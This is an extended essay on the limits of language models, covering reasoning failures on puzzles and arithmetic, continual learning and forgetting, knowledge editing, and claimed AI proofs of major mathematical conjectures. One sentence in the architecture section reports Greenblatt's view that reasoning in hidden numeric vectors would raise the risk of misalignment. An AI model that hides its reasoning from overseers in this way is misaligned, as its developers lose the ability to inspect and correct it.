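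Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Some Tower of Hanoi answers were also too long to write out. Each move takes about ten tokens, so 13 disks need about 80,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek could use. Some outputs included a note that the model was stopping early to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, several models did very well with 15 disks, using fewer than 5,000 tokens instead of the roughly 330,000 needed to list every move. However, Lawsen ran only a few trials.

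Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, removing the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the largest towers but defending their main result. The models had started to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the length limit. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lack of space can't explain errors that early, so Lawsen's objection about length accounts for only some of the failures.

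The revision also tests whether random choices between tokens caused the collapse. When DeepSeek-R1 always chose its most likely token, it collapsed on Tower of Hanoi at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out this randomness as the main cause, but not an accumulation of small errors, because a model's most likely token can be wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues rejected the use of tools because they wanted to measure reasoning. That is a reasonable way to study a model's abilities, but an employer would let an agent use software. The researchers also asked how a model that can't follow a long series of steps could be trusted to write complex code. That question is easy to answer for Tower of Hanoi, because the program is only a few lines long, but it is harder to dismiss for a large program whose design nobody has worked out yet.

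### Newer models, with and without tools

Models have become much better at multiplication since GPT-4, which got 4% of four-digit problems right, but they still fail when the numbers are long enough. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that frontier models got more than half of the problems right at every size up to eight digits, that smaller models collapsed at four digits, and that all of them failed at 15. The extra steps in longer problems could cause such a decline without any special barrier at 15 digits. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit products, and multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes 225. If a model got exactly half of the eight-digit problems right and had the same chance of error on every product, it would get only about 9% of the 15-digit problems right.

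Models also make errors on addition, which is simpler. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length. The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code.

Small models still do poorly on problems that GPT-4 did poorly on in 2023. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that a small open model had an accuracy of 26.5% on three-digit by three-digit multiplication. When the model got the hundreds digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 91% of the time. The model had apparently learned part of the calculation, which is overlooked if each step is treated as simply right or wrong.

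*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) used nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, and again found that accuracy collapsed once the solutions became too long. Tools greatly improved accuracy in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), which gave two frontier models problems that require many steps in sequence. On the deep problems, the models scored 1% without tools and 88% when they could run code.

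The tests of leading models all predate the models released in autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the problem lengths at which models were found to fail may be out of date. The advantage of running code is likely to last longer, because an ordinary program can add 100-digit numbers perfectly with very little computation.

### What a survey of failures found

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviewed hundreds of studies and found persistent trouble with counting, arithmetic and combining facts. In one example, a model could work out the tangent of an angle in a right-angled triangle and state that the tangent of 90° doesn't exist, but it gave a number when asked for the tangent of the triangle's right angle. In another, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given her name.

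The survey's examples come from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and o3-mini, which were at least a year old when it appeared in February 2026. That makes it more useful as a list of things to test than as a description of current models. Song and colleagues call many of these failures "fundamental", meaning that they affect many tasks and usually come from the architecture. But most of the studies they cite observed models' behaviour, which alone can't show that the architecture was the cause. Their account of the Tom Cruise example points to training, since researchers reduced the problem by stating facts in both directions in the training data.

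In Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind*, Song said that scaling alone probably won't fix every failure and that new architectures may be necessary, but called language models "clearly part of the AGI picture". Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute went further, telling the magazine that "we've basically found the limits of transformers". The survey doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because most of the failures it describes could also have come from training.

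### Three explanations for a failure

A model can fail because the network cannot represent a solution, because training did not find one, or because the test prevented it from using a procedure it had learned. Researchers can often tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time.

A limit on what transformers can represent could plausibly explain failures when a model has to give the result of a long calculation immediately, as in the theorems about a single forward pass. It is a poor explanation for the failures in *Faith and Fate*, because Dziri and colleagues note that transformers can express all three tasks. It is even less plausible for reasoning models that go wrong at move 40 of Tower of Hanoi, since they can write down the position of the disks after every move.

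Training explains more of the results. GPT-3 learned to solve problems of the sizes it was trained on, but it didn't learn a method that worked on larger ones. Shojaee and colleagues suggest something similar for River Crossing, where large examples are probably rare on the web. Training also accounts for slips in a procedure the model has learned, because it produced a method that usually works but isn't reliable enough for a long problem. Better training can reduce the error rate, but the formula for compounding errors implies that any rate above zero makes failure likely on a long enough problem unless mistakes are caught.

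The test itself clearly caused the failures on impossible River Crossing puzzles and on towers whose solutions were too long to write out. Test design can also affect results in subtler ways. *LEAD* (2026) describes three setups for the same puzzle, in which the model works through it in one go, restarts repeatedly from the current position, or makes a single move at a time. A failure in one setup doesn't show that the model would fail in the others.

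Premise (1) of the plateau argument is that the architecture can't do X. These tests offer little support for it when X is following a known procedure, because an agent can write a program to do that. The sceptics have a better case when nobody knows the steps in advance and mistakes are hard to notice. The agent then can't hand the work to a program or rely on votes, and small errors can still add up.

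## Revising what a model knows after training

The rules of Tower of Hanoi and long multiplication never change, but a person who works on a real project for months keeps learning things that no textbook contains, and sometimes learns that an earlier belief was wrong. Even a model that is perfect at composition can get the wrong answer if one of the facts it combines is out of date.

Developers normally stop updating a language model's weights before release, and the model loses what it has picked up from a conversation when the session ends. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

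### How new training overwrites old learning

Developers could keep training a model after its release, but training on new tasks often ruins a network's performance on old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network with only two weights can show how it happens. Suppose its output is

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Task A is to output 2 when the input is (1, 1), and task B is to output 3 when the input is (1, 0). If both weights start at zero, training on A raises them equally until they reach (1, 1). Training on B then changes only $w_1$, because the second input is zero, and the weights end at (3, 1). The network now gets B right, but its output for A has risen from 2 to 4.

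The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks. Training on a mixture of A and B would reach them, but training on B alone would not, because B's error doesn't depend on $w_2$. So the forgetting in this example comes from the order of training, not from a limit on what the network can represent.

Large networks have the same problem wherever two tasks share weights. Mixing old examples into the new training works, but for a model that has read much of the internet it means repeating a lot of compute-intensive training. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) calls this effective but impractical for frequent updates. Elastic weight consolidation, which takes less computation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks, but this also makes new tasks harder to learn. *Nested Learning* (2025), the paper behind Behrouz and Mirrokni's post, describes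 forgetting as a natural result of limited capacity. Limited capacity probably explains part of the forgetting in large models, but the two-weight network forgets even though it has room for both tasks.

### The reversal curse

Even when new training does no damage, a model may learn less from a sentence than a person would. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. They used 30 facts that gave the description before the name, each in 30 wordings. The largest GPT-3 model then gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked with the name.

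The curse also held for facts that GPT-3 had learned with the name first. Given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so the training apparently had no effect in that direction. Larger models did no better, and including other facts in both orders in the training data didn't help.

The Tom Cruise example comes from the same work by Berglund and colleagues. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about the parents it had named correctly, it could identify the child only 33% of the time. GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals, but models without that training showed the same gap.

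The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt, where GPT-4 reversed it easily. GPT-4 could therefore make the inference, but it didn't learn the reversed fact through weight updates in training.

Researchers have since reduced the problem while keeping the transformer. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*). *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) changed only the training data, and even a one-layer transformer then learned to reverse facts.

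It is less clear that these fixes give a model a single fact that it can use in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models given ordinary next-token training still scored near 0% on reversed facts. When they hid parts of each sentence and trained the model to fill them in, accuracy rose to 99.5% on a simple artificial dataset, 45% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy fell back to zero if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

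Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the model's internal representations of each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't tell a reversed pair from a pair of unrelated facts. The model had apparently stored two separate entries. An employer might not care, since the model now answers both questions correctly. But if the fact changes, each entry may need a separate correction.

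### Editing one fact and its consequences

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained model, for example so that it treats a person as British instead of American. To count as revising a concept, the edit must also change related answers, so the model's answer for the capital of that person's country should now be London.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested several well-known editing methods on questions of this kind and found that they often failed to update related facts. The method that did best left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models also do worse as more reasoning steps separate the question from the edited fact. Composition and revision are connected, because a model that can combine two old facts may fail to combine an old one with a new one.

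The two-weight network helps to explain why. Let $g_A$ list how strongly each weight affects the answer to question A, and $g_B$ the same for question B. If training changes the weights by $c\,g_B$ to correct B, the answer to A changes by about

$$c\,(g_A \cdot g_B)$$

In the earlier example, $g_A$ is (1, 1), $g_B$ is (1, 0) and $c$ is 2, so the answer to A rises by 2. The size of the change depends on which weights the two questions share, not on whether one answer follows from the other.

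*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found this pattern in real language models. The similarity between two facts' gradients, which are lists like $g_A$ and $g_B$, strongly indicated whether an edit to one would spread to the other. Edits could therefore affect logically unrelated facts and miss related ones. After an edit made "Syria" the correct answer to one question, a model also tended to answer "Syria" to other questions, such as one about a language.

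### Changing a belief during a task

Putting a new fact in the prompt works better than editing, but a model may still rely on a conclusion it reached earlier in the same session. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six kinds of work, including programming, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so remembering how the database works helps its score. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

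The researchers ran each system once with its earlier experience and once with a fresh start on every question. They defined the gain from experience as

$$\frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six tasks.

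| What the system kept | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| History, summarised when long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Extracted facts, retrieved when relevant (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| A "playbook" of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
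| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues observed that leading systems were often "rigid in early, incorrect beliefs" even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In a task on disease outbreaks, misleading correlations seemed to confuse every system, and none learned much. This is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because the systems were given contrary evidence and still didn't revise their beliefs.

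The researchers concluded that keeping the full history beats special memory systems. Their table doesn't fully support this, since Mem0 and the full history had nearly the same gain with GPT-5.4. The table also has no human score, so we can't compare a 25% gain with what a new employee would achieve. The models tested date from before June 2026. Later scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current models can drop wrong guesses about a small game, though doing so with a messy database or a disease outbreak may be harder.

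### The case that this blocks replacement

In a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued against expecting rapid automation, mainly because language models lack continual learning. He wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with the models, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated them five out of ten at these jobs. His main complaint was that they didn't improve, while his human editors kept getting better by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked.

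Patel compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. Each student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the next reads a description of the mistake and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, no student learns to play. He has seen models pick up his taste during a session and lose it at the end. Even when a coding agent summarised its session, it sometimes undid an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

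He estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear. This supports premise (2), that replacing skilled people requires X. But he also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person can in any white-collar work. He thought progress might then be very fast, since copies of one model could pool what they learned in thousands of jobs.

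Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a deeper criticism on Patel's podcast. Founding Fuel's *Are LLMs Just Clever Parrots?* (2025) quotes him as saying that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence". In his view, a language model learns what a person would say next, not what the world will do in response, so it can't learn from unexpected events. This describes pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on results. However, reinforcement learning also normally ends before release, so Sutton's objection still applies to models in use.

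Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that models lack continual learning and that "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it". He also criticised reinforcement learning for rewarding every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns. A person would think about which steps had helped. Such reflection matters even more on the job, where an employee may get one vague comment on a week's work. Karpathy doesn't predict a permanent limit either. He called the problems "tractable, but they're still difficult" in the interview, which Patel titled "AGI is still a decade away".

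### Notes, long contexts and frequent retraining

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's post that people probably learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning does roughly the same. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples to learn from, but he saw these as differences of degree that were shrinking. He also thought a little extra training would already solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that companies hadn't made such training easy to use.

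Greenblatt also questioned premise (2). At the time, software agents couldn't match what a person could do in three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to matter much, so something else was holding the agents back. But as agents improve at short tasks, the inability to learn over months is more likely to become the limit.

In the same comments, an *AI 2027* writer suggested that a developer could simply train its model further every week, and eventually every day, on data that included real work. The writer expected this clumsy method to come first and better ones to follow. The developer would have to deal with catastrophic forgetting, and a company might not want its private records in a model that its competitors also use. Separate weights for each customer would avoid the privacy problem but prevent the pooling of experience that excites Patel.

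Long contexts avoid both problems, but they fill up. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour would use up a million-token context in 20 hours, and six months of full-time work would come to about 50 million tokens. Long contexts also take a lot of memory. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach, 2026) estimates that the keys and values for a million tokens take up about 320 gigabytes in a model with 70 billion weights. The agent therefore has to summarise or search its history, which is how Patel's coding agent lost the reason for a change.

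Newer models seem to make better use of notes. A blog, wdsega (2026), briefly describes a test by Anthropic in which models played the card game Slay the Spire with a lasting memory. From that description, it appears that the memory helped Claude Fable 5 three times as much as it helped the older Opus 4.8. This is thin evidence, and a game gives much clearer feedback than most jobs. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that access to a stored history doesn't show that a system has learned, because learning requires feedback to improve what the system does later. Notes that a model writes about its own performance are especially risky, because it may later retrieve a mistaken guess as though it were a fact.

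For many office jobs, good notes may be enough. A lawyer who joins a case halfway through relies mostly on the file, and a model can read a long file faster than any person. Notes are likely to help less with skills that are hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of what will hold an audience. Patel's saxophone example is persuasive about those skills, but he gives no evidence on how much white-collar work depends on them.

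### Learning at the time of use

Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model is in use. The program copies the model, briefly trains the copy on the examples in the current task, uses it to answer, and usually then deletes it. This lets the model adapt to one task, but it is continual learning only if the changes last.

Behrouz and colleagues tried to make newly learned knowledge last with a two-stage method they call sleep. In the first stage, the method activates unused weights and trains them to reproduce what the faster-changing parts of the model recently learned. In the second, called "dreaming", the model writes its own practice material about the new knowledge, and reinforcement learning rewards material that improves the model's performance.

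Researchers tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage that it could no longer see after training on it. The model got 31.9% right with no training on the passage, 33.4% after ordinary training, and 48.9% with the full sleep method. Without the dreaming stage, in which the model practices on material it wrote itself, the score fell to 35.7%, so most of the improvement came from that stage. When the model had to learn 200 passages at once, its score with the full method was slightly lower, at 46.2%.

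On a small set of Chollet's grid puzzles, a model solved none when it only saw the examples in its prompt, 10% with test-time training and 80% with sleep. The model had about a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. The test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had first removed those that were unsolvable under standard settings. The result shows that a model can learn by changing its weights when learning from the prompt fails, but it is weak evidence of how a leading model would perform in practice.

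### Changing the architecture

*Nested Learning* treats a transformer as having two extremes of memory. Attention takes in new information at every token and loses it when the context ends, while the networks between the attention steps never change after training. The paper adds blocks that update their weights at various rates between these extremes. Its main design, Hope, also replaces attention with a recurrent memory that modifies itself as it processes text.

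At 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer trained on the same data. In another test, models learned two unfamiliar languages one after the other. An ordinary model lost most of what it had learned, while a version with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as when it had learned each language separately.

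But Hope was much worse than the transformer at looking things up. On a test of finding the right one of several marked lines in a text of about 16,000 tokens, Hope scored 14.8% and the transformer scored 61.4%. A version that kept ordinary attention and changed only the other blocks scored 60.8%. The multi-speed memory therefore works as an addition to the transformer, and giving up attention hurts recall. The paper says that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general.

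Recurrence solves a different problem. On two sets of parity questions, the transformer in *Nested Learning* scored 46.4% and 0%, while Hope and an LSTM (a recurrent design from the 1990s) scored 100% on both. Lunt was therefore right that loops can add something, but they don't let a network keep what it learns. Looped transformers don't keep what they learn either, and neither do models that reason by passing lists of numbers forward instead of writing words. Their weights stay the same, and their internal state disappears with the session unless somebody saves it. Greenblatt thought that reasoning in lists of numbers might lead to better continual learning, but that it would greatly increase the risk of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

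Hybrids replace some attention layers with state-space or similar layers. Dubach describes several already in use. AI21's Jamba has one attention layer for every seven state-space layers and handles text about three times as fast as a comparable transformer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has one full attention layer for every three layers of a kind that needs less computation. These designs reduce the computation needed for long contexts, which helps an agent that relies on its history, but they don't make the model learn from that history.

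Yann LeCun proposes a bigger change, to learned world models. Such a system turns what it observes into a compact description and predicts how an action would change that description, without trying to predict every pixel. It can then compare possible actions by their predicted results. In 2025, as Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun said there was "absolutely no way" that today's kind of language model would reach human intelligence, and Founding Fuel reports that he expected such models to be largely obsolete within five years. He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that works on world models.

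A world model might be better at planning than a language model, but it wouldn't automatically be better at continual learning. If its developers fixed its weights at release, it couldn't store new knowledge in them afterward, just as a language model with fixed weights can't. If it kept training, it would need protection against forgetting what it had already learned.

### What the leading models do now

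In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that some laboratory would release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. So far, the public evidence is of research, not products. In July, the newsletter movez said in *Build self-improving agent system with Fable 5 in 14 steps* that Claude Fable 5 didn't update its own weights and that no publicly available model did so in production. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, still described deployed language models as "largely static".

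The limit that Patel and Karpathy described has therefore lasted longer than the failures on grid puzzles, at least in products that outsiders can examine. It comes from how companies train and run their models, since the experiments on sleep and nested learning show that networks with ordinary attention can keep learning on a small scale. Nobody has publicly shown a leading model doing this over months of real work.

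The leading models also seem to be close relatives of the 2017 transformer. Dubach cites a 2025 survey that found only transformers among the top ten models on each major benchmark. Many of these models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. The design saves computation but keeps attention and fixed weights.

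Outsiders mostly have to guess how the newest models are designed and trained. Chinese companies that release their models' weights also reveal the design, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the detailed architecture of their best models. Either company could have added loops or state-space layers without saying so. Either could also be training each new version on records of earlier versions at work, which would be a slow form of continual learning across releases, even though each released model stays fixed.

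## New mathematics by language models

A model whose weights stay fixed after release can still work out something new during a session. Many sceptics doubt that the result is ever really original, because they think language models recombine material from their training data and can't produce the new constructions that original work needs. Ruthenis and Lunt both based their forecasts partly on this view.

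Whether language models only recombine existing work, as sceptics claim, depends on what counts as recombination. A model credited with solving an open problem may have found the answer in an old paper. It may have applied a known method where nobody had tried it, which is how people do most research. Or it may have invented an object that the solution needs and that no earlier paper contains. Only such an invention would fully refute the sceptics' claim. But most skilled jobs rarely require one, so even if the sceptics were right, the limit would mainly protect researchers' jobs from automation.

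### From olympiads to open problems

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That was enough for a gold medal, but the problems already had known solutions. Two months later, Aaronson wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper.

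In October, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem*, the model had only reproduced solutions from the existing literature.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among $n$ points on a plane. Erdős got many such pairs from a square grid. On a grid, each point away from the edge is at distance 5 from 12 others, because $25 = 5^2 + 0^2 = 3^2 + 4^2$, and shrinking the grid fivefold turns those distances into 1. Replacing 25 with a larger number that is a sum of two squares in more ways gives more pairs. The points of the grid correspond to numbers of the form $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1.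 OpenAI said its model's construction used algebraic number theory, which studies more elaborate number systems of this sort. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to meriting publication in a top journal.

Results then came faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks open for more than 50 years. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reported that the trick was to tell the model not to give up. Around the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a theorem about quantum games that Henry Yuen, a specialist, had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen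 (2026) wrote that he felt strongly that these problems were important.

| Date (2026) | What AI proved, alone or with people | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations | A smoothly flowing fluid, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time |
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture | Some puzzles are hard to solve even very roughly |
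| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | The number of primes stays within a tight distance of its predicted value |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | No polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant |

The Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems each carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran a new model on all six open prize problems, with up to 10,000 agents working at once for about 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company hadn't expected the model to solve any of the problems.

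The October release contained 722 papers on 372 groups of problems and took far less computation per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) says that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Aaronson's November post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic produced a proof of VP ≠ VNP before OpenAI did.

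### What was new in the Unique Games proof

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. Quanta Magazine (2018) explains it as a colouring puzzle. In the puzzle, lines join dots, and each line has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. One rule might pair red with blue, blue with green and green with red. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because you can try each colour for one dot and follow the lines to the rest. If a few rules conflict with the others, this method can go wrong immediately, and you can't tell which rules to ignore.

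The theorem, as Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists it, covers any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and ½. With enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of puzzle:

- some colouring obeys at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules;
- no colouring obeys more than a share $\delta$.

The two shares might be 99% and 1%. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this task would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Almost no theorists think that is possible. The theorem also implies other limits. One concerns splitting a network in two so that as many lines as possible cross the split. A well-known algorithm always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

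To prove such a theorem, you translate a hard logic puzzle into a colouring puzzle. The translation uses an error-correcting code to spread each answer to the logic puzzle over many dots, and its rules compare copies of the answer that differ by random noise. A correct encoding of a real solution must obey nearly all the rules, and if the logic puzzle has no solution, every colouring must break nearly all of them. Strong noise is needed to reject false answers, but it also makes correct encodings fail.

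Human researchers got stuck on this tradeoff. In 2018 they proved a weaker statement, the 2-to-2 conjecture, with a linear code. If the noise is a random matrix of rank $r$ over a number system with $q$ elements, an honest answer survives it with probability

$$q^{-r}$$

The smallest possible values are $q = 2$ and $r = 1$, so an honest answer survives at most half the time, while the full conjecture needs it to survive nearly always. Windows on Theory's *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018) joked that it isn't easy to construct a number system with 1.1 elements or a matrix of rank 0.1, which would give survival rates of about 91% and 93%, respectively.

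The AI's proof avoids the problem with a device that Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, calls a "latent alphabet gadget". Honest answers now come from a nonlinear decoder that works on a much larger hidden space. The noise rarely changes this decoder's output, roughly as 7.02 still rounds to 7 after you add a little noise to it. But the noise still disturbs the linear strategies that a false answer would have to use. The proof can then rule out false answers with a theorem from the earlier human work.

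Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, read the proof on the night of its release. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the construction a "completely new bizarre code" and said that it was neither of the two codes theorists usually use. She was reading the paper for the first time, found it horribly written, and still suspected that a more natural proof might exist. But few people were more likely to recognise a familiar idea. Xie also rated the gadget as new, meaning that an AI search had found no precedent for it, although its parts were classical. Moshkovitz's opinion should count for more than a search done by an AI.

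The Unique Games proof therefore contains old parts and a new construction, as most good human proofs do. Other October results fit the sceptics' description better. Many proofs in the 38 groups of problems that Xie examined combined established tools. One applied a 1983 theorem about maps between spaces to a famous question about a group. Some papers came close to earlier work without citing it. None introduced a new foundational theory on the scale of the largest in modern mathematics. A sceptic can still claim that models are unable to build such theories, but very few mathematicians have built one either, and their jobs don't require it.

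### What people contributed

People had come close to some of these results. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that in September Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours that OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Minzer and two doctoral students had recently proved a related conjecture with a new code of their own, and they posted their 95-page paper three days after he heard the rumours. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) says that Minzer had spent seven years on related problems, and that OpenAI's result was stronger.

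Credit for Navier–Stokes is harder to assign. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. According to Buckmaster's statement, as summarised in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI first prompted its model after information about their work had reached the company. OpenAI said its agents never saw that work, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the model was trained on the pair's private drafts. Still, the Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence of originality than the Unique Games proof.

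Alpöge chose the direction of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem and then moved to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026) describes another collaboration, in which a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong reduced the problem to an optimisation over 14 variables and an AI worked out how to solve it, but the paper credits the AI with the overwhelming majority of the novel ideas.

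In June, Terence Tao pictured a future in which people do the creative parts of mathematics and AI does most of the technical grunt work (recalled in Willison, 2026). By November, these roles were sometimes reversed. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) reports choosing the problem and building the software that organised the models, while instances of an unreleased Anthropic model proposed, combined and tested the ideas.

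People still do much of the work of making proofs understandable. The Komlós conjecture says that, given any number of vectors of length at most 1, you can add or subtract each one so that every coordinate of the total stays below a fixed constant. An AI agent's proof used advanced theory, and *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts how mathematicians then found much simpler proofs. Nobody has yet done this for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

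### Does it matter that a computer can check a proof?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that mathematics is a special case. Lean, the proof checker that verified many of them, can provide the automatic score that reinforcement learning needs. It also helps after training, because a system can make many attempts and keep one that passes. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 3,000 independent attempts will include at least one success about 95% of the time ($1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$). Without a checker, it would be hard to find a correct proof among the 3,000 attempts.

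*A Discovery by Accident?*, a sceptical essay by vzocca, makes a related argument that the Erdős result is a striking product of "truth-blind generation" and not evidence of understanding. This may be right about understanding, but it doesn't show that models can't produce new constructions. A checker can't supply good ideas, and random guessing would never reach proofs this long. Blind search is also an unlikely explanation because the average October result took little computation.

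The reply is much stronger as a warning about other kinds of work. *The Rising Sea*, a work of fiction, describes a world in which reasoning models master advanced mathematics but nobody can extend their reasoning beyond what a computer can verify. Its picture of mathematics was roughly right. Whether the rest is right depends on how well models do when checks are slow, partial or missing.

According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the October papers came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI retracted over a sign error did not. The models were much worse at explaining their proofs than at producing them, and Lean can't check explanations. Moshkovitz found that the citations were often irrelevant and needed another model's help to piece together the main claims. We would expect strong proofs and poor explanations if training had rewarded correctness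 much more than clarity, although OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the training.

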